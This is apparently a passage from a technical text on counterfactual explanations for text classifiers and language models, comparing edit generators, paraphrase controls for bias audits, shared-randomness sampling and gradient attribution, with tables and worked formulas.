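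RELITC's edits can also be made shorter. On 100 Yelp reviews, the researchers replaced its gradient-based method of finding important words with SHAP, which only needs to query the model, and the average edit shrank from 11.9% of the words to 8.4%. People sometimes make smaller edits than the programs do. Those who rewrote sexist tweets to be inoffensive changed 15.7% of the words, while RELITC's edits averaged 29.0% and MiCE's 54.0%. The gap is large, though the sets of texts differ because the programs also had to edit tweets that were not sexist.

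Several edits can be equally short, so finding the shortest edit would not identify a single explanation. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, describe a classifier that put the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" under science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" moved it to business, and so did replacing "time" with "investment". The generator determines which edit an investigator sees. An investigator who sees only "jobs" will conclude that the classifier relied on the subject of the headline, while one who sees only "investment" will conclude that one financial word is enough to override the subject.

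To choose between such edits, their program, CAT, scores the text on 42 additional subtopics, such as medicine or politics, and prefers edits that clearly change a few of these scores. Chemmengath and colleagues call the "investment" edit less intuitive, since money is a form of investment and the word "technologies" is still there. In user studies with 75 people, participants found it easier to predict the classifier's label with CAT's explanations than with MiCE's. But both edits flip the label, so both describe the classifier correctly. Someone looking for flaws in the classifier would learn more from the "investment" edit, which CAT is designed to pass over.

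### Rewriting to order

Wu and colleagues released Polyjuice, a general-purpose generator, in 2021. They made it by further training the language model GPT-2 on pairs of original and altered sentences. The user supplies a sentence and a code for the kind of change. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. The user can also put a blank where the change should go.

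Polyjuice generates sentences without using any information about the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that Polyjuice becomes an explanation method only when the investigator runs the classifier on these sentences and keeps those that change the prediction most. This assumes that Polyjuice's eight kinds of change include whatever the classifier relies on.

The newsgroup classifier that had learned from email headers shows how this can fail. Polyjuice might negate a sentence about God or change "all" to "some", and one of these edits might well change the prediction slightly. The investigator would then report the edit with the largest effect, which would be about religion, and would miss the word "Posting" unless Polyjuice happened to delete it. LIME found that word because it eventually deletes every word.

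Polyjuice also doesn't aim for a particular label. *AutoCAD* (2022) counts this as a drawback for producing training data, because people then have to label each new sentence. An investigator explaining a classifier can use the classifier's own labels, but many of the sentences will not change its prediction. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice must be trained on pairs of original and counterfactual sentences, which many tasks lack.

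Generated sentences sometimes contain stray words. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some sentences from Polyjuice still contained the words BLANK or EMPTY, which had to be removed. If an investigator missed one, the classifier might be responding to the stray word instead of the intended edit.

### Training a generator against a critic

Robeer and colleagues wanted realistic counterfactuals without access to the classifier's internals. Their program, CounterfactualGAN, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces altered texts, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce texts that the discriminator classifies as real.

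BERT first turns the original text *x* into vectors. The generator *G* changes these vectors to suit the target output *y′*, and a decoder turns the result back into words:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(G(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\, y')\big)$$

The discriminator also estimates which output the vectors belong to, and it learns this from the classifier's own predictions. In this way the generator finds out what the classifier responds to through queries alone. To discourage unnecessary changes, training also sends the altered vectors back through the generator, with the original output *y* as the target, and penalises any difference from the starting point. If *z* stands for the original vectors, the aim is

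$$G\big(G(z, y'),\, y\big) \approx z$$

CounterfactualGAN assumes that a change its generator can undo is a small change. But a generator that always swaps "blond woman" for "big man", and back again, makes a large change and undoes it perfectly. Robeer and colleagues print a similar example, in which a classifier had to decide whether the text "a blond woman in a black shirt is standing behind a counter" fits the statement "The woman has her hair pulled back in a bun". When CounterfactualGAN changed "blond woman" to "big man", the classifier's answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction".

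The edit changes the woman to a man and also removes the word "blond". The change of person is the more obvious reason for the result, because a man cannot be the woman in the statement, but the statement is about hair, so the missing word could matter too. Running the classifier on "a blond man" would show whether changing the person is enough.

CounterfactualGAN reached its target outputs more reliably than four other methods in six of nine combinations of dataset and model. With a BERT classifier of film reviews, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the next best method scored 0.65. With BERT on the task in the example above, it scored 0.46, and one other method scored higher, at 0.49.

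In a test of realism, 196 English speakers saw pairs of altered texts and chose the more natural one in each pair. For film reviews, they preferred CounterfactualGAN's text to text with words simply deleted in 66% of cases and the reverse in 32%, so the generator's sentences were often unnatural too. This may be because the discriminator's input is vectors rather than the decoded sentence.

Robeer and colleagues also used a criterion that is almost the opposite of minimality. They scored counterfactuals higher when they were further from the original in meaning, because people need to be able to see the difference.

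### Prompting a large language model

Instruction-following language models made most of this machinery optional. FIZLE (2024) prompts a model such as GPT-4 for a counterfactual. In its "guided" version, the model first lists the important words and then edits some of them. But the list is only the language model's guess. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tested FIZLE with Llama3-8B on news articles and found that in 64.5% of cases, some of the listed words did not appear in the article.

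Their first method, ZeroCF, gets the words from a feature attribution method instead. It trains a BERT classifier on the task and uses LIME, SHAP or one of two gradient methods to find the words that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. It then gives a language model the text, the predicted label and the list of words, and asks for a counterfactual.

FitCF, the second method, adds worked examples to the prompt. It sorts the dataset into clusters of similar texts, picks texts near the centre of each cluster, and writes a counterfactual for each with ZeroCF. It then discards any counterfactual that fails to flip the BERT classifier's label. The final prompt contains eight or ten of the remaining pairs, along with the new text and its list of words.

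Wang and colleagues took the important words from BERT but measured the flip rate on the language model that wrote the edits, which also labelled the original and edited texts. ZeroCF therefore assumes that the two models rely on the same words. If BERT had learned to use email headers and the language model had not, ZeroCF would have the language model edit words that don't affect its labels.

On film reviews, the list of words made little difference. When the researchers left it out, the flip rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. A language model can turn a positive review into a negative one without any information about what the classifier relied on.

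The table gives results for the news articles, with SHAP as the attribution method for ZeroCF and FitCF. The second number in each cell is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original.

| Language model | FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.5%, 0.61 | 98.0%, 0.27 | 94.0%, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0%, 1.14 | 55.5%, 0.79 | 62.0%, 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5%, 0.22 | 25.0%, 0.74 | 39.0%, 0.34 |

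Wang and colleagues conclude that FitCF consistently beats the other methods, but for Llama3-8B it flipped fewer labels than ZeroCF. Its clearest gain was with the largest model, where it flipped 77.0% of labels when a simple gradient method supplied the words. Those edits made 0.99 changes per original word, about as many as writing a new article of the same length, so the flips provide little information about the original.

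The largest model's label also flipped least often overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model understands the context better, so changing a few words is less likely to alter its label. The experiment cannot confirm this, because a larger model both wrote and judged the edits. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

### Comparing the generators on one classifier

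In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) kept the classifier separate from the generators. They used five methods to explain a BERT classifier on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, SST-2 and QNLI. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence answers the question.

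Two of the methods use the classifier's gradients. HotFlip uses them to choose replacement words that are expected to change the output most, whether or not the result makes sense. CLOSS works similarly, but only uses words that are plausible in that position according to a language model. The other methods are Polyjuice and the two versions of FIZLE, with GPT-4-Turbo as the language model.

| Method | SST-2: flipped | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flipped | QNLI: perplexity |
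|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

McAleese and Keane treat low perplexity, which means that GPT-2 predicts a text well, as a sign of natural writing. By this measure, the language models produce more natural text than the gradient methods, though the gradient methods flip more labels. McAleese and Keane recommend combining the two approaches.

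GPT-4-Turbo did well on film reviews and badly on QNLI. On reviews, it probably distinguishes positive from negative text in much the same way as the classifier. On QNLI, it was less successful when it first listed the important words, which suggests that the words it listed were often not the ones BERT used. It also wrote its edits without feedback from the classifier, while CLOSS could test one candidate after another.

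The high flip rates need the same caution. CLOSS flipped the classifier's prediction on 99% of the QNLI pairs with edits that left the texts 95% similar to the originals. Such small edits probably changed whether the sentence answers the question less often than that, and many of the flips were probably mistakes by the classifier. The flips show how the classifier behaves, but a reader could easily take them for facts about questions and answers.

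The perplexity figures don't show that a text is an ordinary input for the classifier. Wang and colleagues, who also used GPT-2, found a perplexity of about 310 for the original SST-2 reviews. Polyjuice's sentences, at 139, are more predictable than real reviews, which McAleese and Keane attribute to Polyjuice rewriting much of the original. The two papers may have averaged differently, but if the sentences should resemble real inputs, a value near 310 would be better than 139, and guided FIZLE would rank above Polyjuice.

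People's judgements also disagree with perplexity. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) tested three generators on statements from the US Federal Reserve, which a classifier labels as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. The generators were Polyjuice, RELITC and PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards a chosen label as it generates text.

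| Generator | Reached target label | Perplexity | Fluency, rated by the public (1–5) | Plausibility, rated by experts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 34% | 91 | 3.40 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 51% | 37 | 2.86 | 1.83 |
| RELITC | 74% | 101 | 3.43 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity but the worst human ratings, partly because its texts often stopped mid-sentence. Across 1,500 ratings from the public, perplexity had almost no correlation with fluency. Texts with fewer edits tended to get higher ratings.

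The experts, who worked at central banks, rated only a handful of texts, so their column is much less certain. None of the generators impressed them. They complained that Polyjuice made irrelevant changes, and that RELITC used technical terms in ways that were wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. Even if such a sentence is fluent, the real policy statements used to train a classifier will rarely contain anything like it.

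Dobiczek and colleagues then added a generator that prompts GPT-4o with a few example statements for each label. It reached the target label more often than the other three generators, and its texts seemed plausible, but its edits were longer than RELITC's. The researchers warn that a generator like this can change the prediction while revealing little about the classifier.

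## Comparing a targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase

An investigator might change "man" to "woman" in a medical question to learn how the patient's gender affects the model's answer. But the edit also changes the wording, and language models often answer differently when a question is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. If the answer changes, the cause could be the gender or the wording.

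### One value, many wordings

Some edits change more than one thing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put phrases such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions. Six models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. One question already began with a 25-year-old woman coming to the physician, and MedGemma changed its answer to it for four of the six phrases. But the phrases had added a race, contradicted the patient's age and sometimes her sex, and broken the grammar. Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test and not a clean causal intervention. They also let the models choose words partly at random, and they did not measure how often a harmless rewording would have changed the answers.

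Researchers in causal inference use the term "compound treatment" for an edit that changes more than one thing at once. Yang and colleagues argue that even a careful one-word gender swap is a compound treatment, because it changes the word as well as the gender.

The same value of a concept can be worded in many ways. For example, a medical chart can state that a patient is a White man or imply it by giving a name. The effect of being a White man is a single number only if all these wordings affect the model equally. Statisticians call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance.

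Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had Gemma 3 12B rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. They changed only the patients' names and compared White men with seven other combinations of race and sex. On average, the other patients' ratings were 0.133 points higher than those of a White man named Greg Baker, but only 0.010 higher than those of one named Todd Walsh. An investigator who used one name per group could have mistaken the model's response to the name "Greg Baker" for an effect of race.

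Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested the assumption with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement, and recorded how each signal changed the answers. The changes from two kinds of signal for the same race had an average correlation of about 0.66, while those from one kind of signal for two different races had a correlation of about 0.98. The changes therefore depended more on the kind of signal than on the race it conveyed. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to get higher outcomes than White users with one signal and lower outcomes with another.

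Wording can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't recognize the concept. OLMo-2 never guessed that a user was Black from a request in African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

### A paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues measure how much the output changes when only the wording changes, then test whether the targeted edit changes it more. They do not try to separate a concept from its wording.

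Their main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. To calculate that share, they count the tokens that the targeted edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide that count by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the share. If every attempt misses, they normally use the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the targeted edit. In one patient's account of aching arms, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

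The targeted edit and the paraphrase need to be similar in size because larger paraphrases affect models more. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could manage their problem at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would make the swap look harmless.

A simpler control adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This needs no second model, but the sentence is always the same length. Several edits that rewrote much of the text had significantly larger effects than the fixed sentence, but their effects were not significantly larger than those of the matched paraphrases. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this discrepancy to the difference in size between the edits and the fixed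 sentence.

### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

The flip rate does not count an edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, even though "no" becomes three times as likely. It does count an edit that lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.48, even though the model's probabilities barely change.

To avoid this, the researchers compare the full probability distributions before and after the edit, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

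$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12 \sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The sums run over the possible answers *k*. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For the change from 0.95 to 0.85, the probability of "yes" under *M* is 0.90, and the divergence is 0.021. For the change from 0.52 to 0.48, the divergence is 0.001.

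Each prompt has two divergences, one for the targeted edit *x′* and one for the paraphrase *x″*, and the test uses their difference:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x_i), f(x'_i)\big) - \mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x_i), f(x''_i)\big)$$

Here *f* returns the probabilities of the answers. If a paraphrase lowers the probability in the example from 0.95 to 0.90, its divergence is 0.007, and Δ is 0.014. A one-sided paired *t*-test checks whether the average Δ over all prompts is above zero. Almost any edit will disturb the answers to some questions, so the test compares the two edits on the same question. In simulations with effects of known size, the test detected moderate effects almost every time when it used the divergence. When it used the flip rate, it detected them little more often than its false alarm rate of about 5%. However, many commercial services don't return the probabilities needed to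 calculate the divergence.

The divergence also has no direction. Where they expect one, Yang and colleagues use a regression. They code a gender swap as *d* = +1 if it makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male, and fit

$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{paraphrase}} = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where *y* is the log-odds of one of the two answers. Reactions to wording that raise *y* in some texts and lower it in others tend to cancel out, so *β* measures the consistent shift.

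### What exceeded the paraphrases

The table shows what the researchers found on four of the sets of texts that they tested.

| Texts | Targeted edits | Models | Result against matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 919 MedQA exam questions | Gender swap | Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 8B: 14.9% flips against 14.1%, not significant; 70B: 7.4% against 6.0%, *p* = 0.038 |
| 100 MedPerturb patient cases | Gender swap, gender removal, hedging, colourful language | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 5 of 120 tests significant |
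| 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses | Gender swap | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Female version lowers the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 |
| 70 DiscrimEval decision scenarios | 14 changes of gender, race or age | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0 of 14 changes significant |

On MedQA, the gap between 14.9% and 14.1% for the smaller model is about seven questions out of 919. The larger model changed its answers less often after either kind of edit, but the gender swap had a slightly larger effect than the paraphrase. The well-known near-tie therefore holds for only one of the two models and doesn't show that gender swaps never matter.

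MedPerturb concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. In the new analysis, neither gender edit had a significant effect on any of the three questions about the patient's care. All five significant results involved colourful language, such as exclamations and "really", and the 8B model. The 120 tests are not fully independent, because they apply five measures to each of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The five significant results cover only two of those combinations.

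In the biographies, swapping the gender shifted the models' log-odds in a consistent direction. A drop of 0.5 in the log-odds turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.38, and 0.95 into 0.92. But the models were usually far more certain than that, since their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the swap rarely changed the answer. For the 32B model, it flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. An investigator who looked only at flips might have concluded that the model was practically unbiased.

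#### Checking the test itself

A test that rarely detects an effect might be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, at least 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question but made the patient one year older. With the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline, at *p* = 0.046.

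The positive control shows only that the test can detect an enormous effect. The biographies are better evidence that it can detect small ones, but there were 45 times as many biographies as MedPerturb cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used a more informative control in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a study of hiring, lending and medical triage. They planted disparities of known sizes and checked that their estimates tracked those sizes. They then found no significant effect of the applicant's name in any of 36 planned comparisons.

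### How much a null result shows

**The paraphrase may change the meaning.** If it does, the targeted edit has to have a larger effect than a change in both meaning and wording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. The problem is minor for the gender edits on MedPerturb, since 98% of their paraphrases matched the target size and most changed very few words. It is serious for hedging and colourful language, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. One long paraphrase adds that the patient's pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asks whether to consider it urgent. A model that judges whether a patient needs care ought to respond to both additions. On whether patients should visit a clinic, paraphrases flipped the 70B model's answers 10 percentage points more often than hedging did. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak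 evidence about whether hedging influences the model.

**The samples are small.** On MedQA, treating the two sets of flips as independent gives a rough 95% interval from −2.4 to +4.0 percentage points for the smaller model's extra flips after a gender swap. The data are compatible with no gender effect, or with one on as many as one question in 25. MedPerturb has only 100 cases, so an interval around a flip rate of about 10% would be roughly plus or minus 6 points. These wide intervals are a strong reason not to treat the null results as evidence that a medical model is fair, although the divergence is more sensitive than these figures suggest.

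Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. To show that an effect is negligible, an investigator has to choose a margin and show that the effect lies within it. Young and Matthews did this for 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set of patient descriptions for testing bias in pain treatment. They required the 90% interval around each difference to fall inside the margin. Of 238 differences in rated pain severity, 237 were within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less clear, because nine of the 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid could have exceeded 10 percentage points. Their study compares identities directly and has no paraphrase control, but the same kind of test would work on the difference between an edit and a paraphrase.

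**A model may respond to both the concept and the wording.** In the simulations, Yang and colleagues assume that the targeted edit has the same wording effect as the paraphrase, plus a separate concept effect, so the edit changes the output more. But a common word such as "she" may disturb the model less than an unusual synonym does, so matching the number of tokens doesn't guarantee that the wording effects match. Suppose the random effect of wording on the log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.5 for paraphrases and 0.3 for the gender swap, and the concept adds an independent effect with a standard deviation of 0.4. The swap's total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, the same as the paraphrase's, and the test would miss a concept effect larger than the swap's wording effect.

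The DiscrimEval results show a related weakness. Describing the person as Black instead of White raised the 70B model's log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00, but the divergence didn't exceed that of the paraphrases. Suppose a demographic edit raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The changes are the same size, but only the demographic edit consistently favours one group. The researchers report the average shift for the demographic edits but not for the paraphrases. They did not use the directional regression here because it is less suited to comparisons with a single reference profile. The result of 0 of 14 therefore doesn't settle whether the models favoured some groups, and a test of the average shift would be more relevant to discrimination.

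The opposite error is also possible. An edit may have a larger effect than its paraphrase because the new words also suggest something else, such as the social class that people associate with a name. Using several wordings for each value helps, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each wording instead of a single average.

### Holding the sampling noise fixed

A chatbot that picks words partly at random can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how consistently eight models responded to stereotype statements. The models' choices were inconsistent in 6.3% of cases across three identical requests and in 10.5% across three equivalent wordings.

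Yang and colleagues also tested each MedPerturb edit against this sampling noise, drawing ten answers per prompt. The edits changed the answers significantly more than repetition did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, no measure showed a significant effect when the edits were compared with paraphrases. The researchers caution that the two tests use different statistics and that the paraphrase test is more demanding, so the paraphrases may not fully explain why those 12 effects lost significance. But repeating the original prompt can't show how a model reacts to new wording, whatever the statistic.

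Sampling noise can also be removed instead of measured, by using the same random numbers before and after the edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token *v*, the sampler draws a random number *g<sub>v</sub>* from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks

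$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \left(\log p_v + g_v\right)$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the model's probability for the token. This gives each token exactly the right chance of selection, but keeps the randomness separate from the model. The investigator can store the random numbers, edit the prompt and use them again.

Suppose the original prompt gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the edited prompt gives them 0.7 and 0.3. With fresh random numbers for each run, two runs on the original prompt produce different tokens 48% of the time, and a run on the original prompt differs from a run on the edited prompt 46% of the time, so the edit seems to have made no difference. With shared random numbers, two runs on the original prompt never differ, and the edit changes the token in 10% of cases, which equals the shift in probability.

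Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from an existing text by inferring random numbers that would have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this idea to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the random numbers so that the new text stays similar to the original.

A drawback of this similarity, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, is that the method always makes the original token more likely to appear again. The shared random numbers also apply to tokens, not meanings, so if the edited run adds a word early on, the numbers for later positions no longer line up with the same parts of the text.

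The method requires the model's probabilities and control over the sampler. Users of a commercial service can at best set a seed, a number that starts its random generator. Young and Matthews found this to be a weak substitute. When they changed the patient's identity, using the same seed typically reduced the share of changed answers by only about a tenth. It made almost no difference for half of the model configurations that accepted a seed, including every one with extended reasoning. Even perfect control of the sampler would not solve the problem of the compound edit, because a new wording can change the probabilities themselves.

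### Correcting for what else changed

If an edit changes several features of a text, an investigator can try to adjust statistically for the unwanted changes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, for experiments on how a text affects an outcome, such as how civil a comment seems to readers. The treatment is latent, meaning it is a property of the text rather than a particular word. They produce the texts by strengthening one feature inside a language model as it writes, which also tends to change other features.

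A good embedding, the list of numbers that encodes a text's content, also encodes the treatment. If we adjusted by comparing texts with the same embedding, the strengthened feature would be equally strong in both, and we couldn't measure its effect. Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtract the prediction, and use what remains, *X̃*, as the control.

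They prove a limit on the remaining bias:

$$|\tau(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{\tau}(\tilde{x})| \le 2L\delta$$

*τ* is the true average effect for texts with controls *x̃*, and *τ̃* is the estimate. The distance *δ* limits how much the treated and untreated texts differ in other features after the adjustment, and *L* limits how quickly the outcome responds to those features. Each group's average outcome can be off by at most *Lδ*, which gives the factor of 2. If *L* is 3 and *δ* is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.6 of the true effect. But in a real experiment, nobody observes *L* or *δ* directly.

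The subtraction can also remove differences that the investigator needs to adjust for. Suppose the treated texts average 120 words and the untreated ones 80. When a treatment has two levels, the best prediction of a text's length from its treatment is its group's average, so subtracting that prediction gives both groups an average of zero. The method will then treat a 120-word treated text and an 80-word untreated text as equally long, and count any effect of length as an effect of the treatment.

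Feldman and colleagues tested the correction on real texts with simulated outcomes, where the true average effect was always 5. The correction produced much less bias than controlling for the full embeddings. But they generated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings *X̃*, so the controls contained the features that influenced the outcome. An unwanted difference in average length, which the subtraction hides, would not have affected those outcomes.

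## Gradient attribution and counterfactual edits compared

Gradient attribution uses a model's weights to explain a prediction without changing the text. A neural model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its output changes smoothly as those numbers change. Gradient attribution scores each token in the original text by how fast the output changes as the token's embedding changes. A counterfactual edit measures how the output changes when the text itself changes, and the two methods can disagree completely about the same word.

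### What the scores measure

Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the embedding of the *i*-th token, *e* the embeddings of the whole text, and *f(e)* the output, such as the probability of "positive". The gradient ∇<sub>i</sub>*f(e)* is a list of slopes, one for each number in *e<sub>i</sub>*. It predicts the effect of a small change *δ* to that token's embedding:

$$f(e_1, \dots, e_i + \delta, \dots, e_n) \approx f(e) + \nabla_i f(e) \cdot \delta$$

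Investigators want one score per token, not hundreds of slopes, so they often take the length of the gradient:

$$s_i^{\text{grad}} = \lVert \nabla_i f(e) \rVert_2$$

The length of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the token's embedding moves. Because a length is never negative, it doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the label. The mean of the gradient's components has a sign, but positive and negative components cancel. A gradient with components 3 and −3 has a length of about 4.2 and a mean of 0.

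**Gradient times input** multiplies the slopes by the embedding itself:

$$s_i^{\text{g}\times\text{i}} = \nabla_i f(e) \cdot e_i$$

Setting *δ* to −*e<sub>i</sub>* in the first formula shows that this is the predicted fall in the output if zeros replaced the token's embedding. The prediction assumes that the slope at the original text stays the same all the way to zero.

**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. The investigator chooses a baseline *b* that stands for a text without information, such as all zeros or the embedding of a mask token, and adds up the slopes along the straight line from *b* to *e*:

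$$s_i^{\text{IG}} = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_i f\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the token scores add up to *f(e)* − *f(b)*, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at, say, 100 points on the line.

A counterfactual edit gives the exact difference *f(e′)* − *f(e)* without using gradients, and *e* and *e′* both come from actual texts. But it doesn't score individual tokens or show the effect of edits the investigator didn't try.

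Gradient methods rely on points in embedding space that don't correspond to actual text. A vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 separate points in a space of hundreds of dimensions. The gradient at "great" describes how the model's output changes immediately around that word's point, where there are no other words. Integrated gradients uses points such as the one 40% of the way from the mask token to "great", which no sentence can produce. The model never received such inputs in training, so the out-of-distribution objection to LIME's broken sentences applies here too, though it is easier to overlook because there are no odd sentences to read.

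In *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020) describe a program that edits a film review by moving a word's embedding until the classifier predicts the other label. The resulting point matches no word, so the program outputs the nearest one. It changed "The film is awful" to "The film is truly", which the classifier labelled positive. The nearest word may not have the same effect as the point it replaces, so the edit is evidence only after someone has run the classifier on the new sentence.

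### Two functions small enough to check

Suppose that *x* is 1 if a certain word is in the text and 0 if it is not, and that the model returns

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(10(x - 0.5)\big), \qquad f'(x) = 10\, f(x)\big(1 - f(x)\big)$$

With the word present, the output is 0.993 and the gradient is 0.066. Deleting the word lowers the output to 0.007, a change of about 0.99. The gradient is small because the output is close to its maximum, where the curve is nearly flat. Researchers call this saturation. The gradient is accurate for a small change, such as lowering *x* from 1 to 0.99, which would hardly affect the output. But a word is either present or absent, so deleting it lowers *x* from 1 to 0.

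Gradient times input is also 0.066, since *x* is 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 0.987, the full effect of the deletion, as completeness requires when there is only one feature.

Using the log-odds as the output removes the saturation from this example. The log-odds are 10(*x* − 0.5), so the slope is 10 everywhere, and gradient times input equals the change from −5 to 5. For gradient times input, switching from the probability to the log-odds changes the size of the scores but not their order, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by *f*(1 − *f*), which is the same for every token in a text. With integrated gradients, this factor changes along the line, so the order of the tokens can change too. This fits the finding in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) that switching between probabilities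 and log-odds made a considerable difference only for integrated gradients.

A different problem can arise with just two words. Suppose a review calls a film "wonderful" and "superb", and *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> record whether each word is present. One model gives its top score if either word is present, while another does so only if both are.

| At *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 | Either word is enough: min(1, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Both are needed: max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1) |
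|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each word | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output if one word goes | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output if both words go | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, for each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest edit that brings the output to 0 | delete both words | delete either word |

For the first model, the gradient is 0 and deleting either word alone leaves the output unchanged, as if neither word mattered. But deleting both would make the output 0. An investigator has to delete both together to find this out, and a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs to try.

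Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 because the output rises along half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is flat along the other half. The order of the two halves differs between the models, but the total is the same. Shapley values also give each word 0.5 in both models, as does LIME if it weights the four possible texts equally. These scores divide the total effect of 1 fairly between the words. But a reader who sees 0.5 beside "superb" might expect the output to fall by 0.5 without it, which happens in neither model.

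### Necessary and sufficient words

In the first model, each word is sufficient for the top score and neither is necessary. In the second, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues, whose comparison of explanations on income and credit data came up earlier, turn this distinction into two probabilities for a feature *x<sub>j</sub>* and a prediction *y\**:

$$\alpha = \Pr(y \neq y^* \text{ when only } x_j \text{ changes}), \qquad \beta = \Pr(y = y^* \text{ when } x_j \text{ stays and the rest vary})$$

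*α* measures necessity and *β* measures sufficiency. If the other word is equally likely to be present or absent, each word has *α* = 0 and *β* = 1 in the first model, and *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 in the second.

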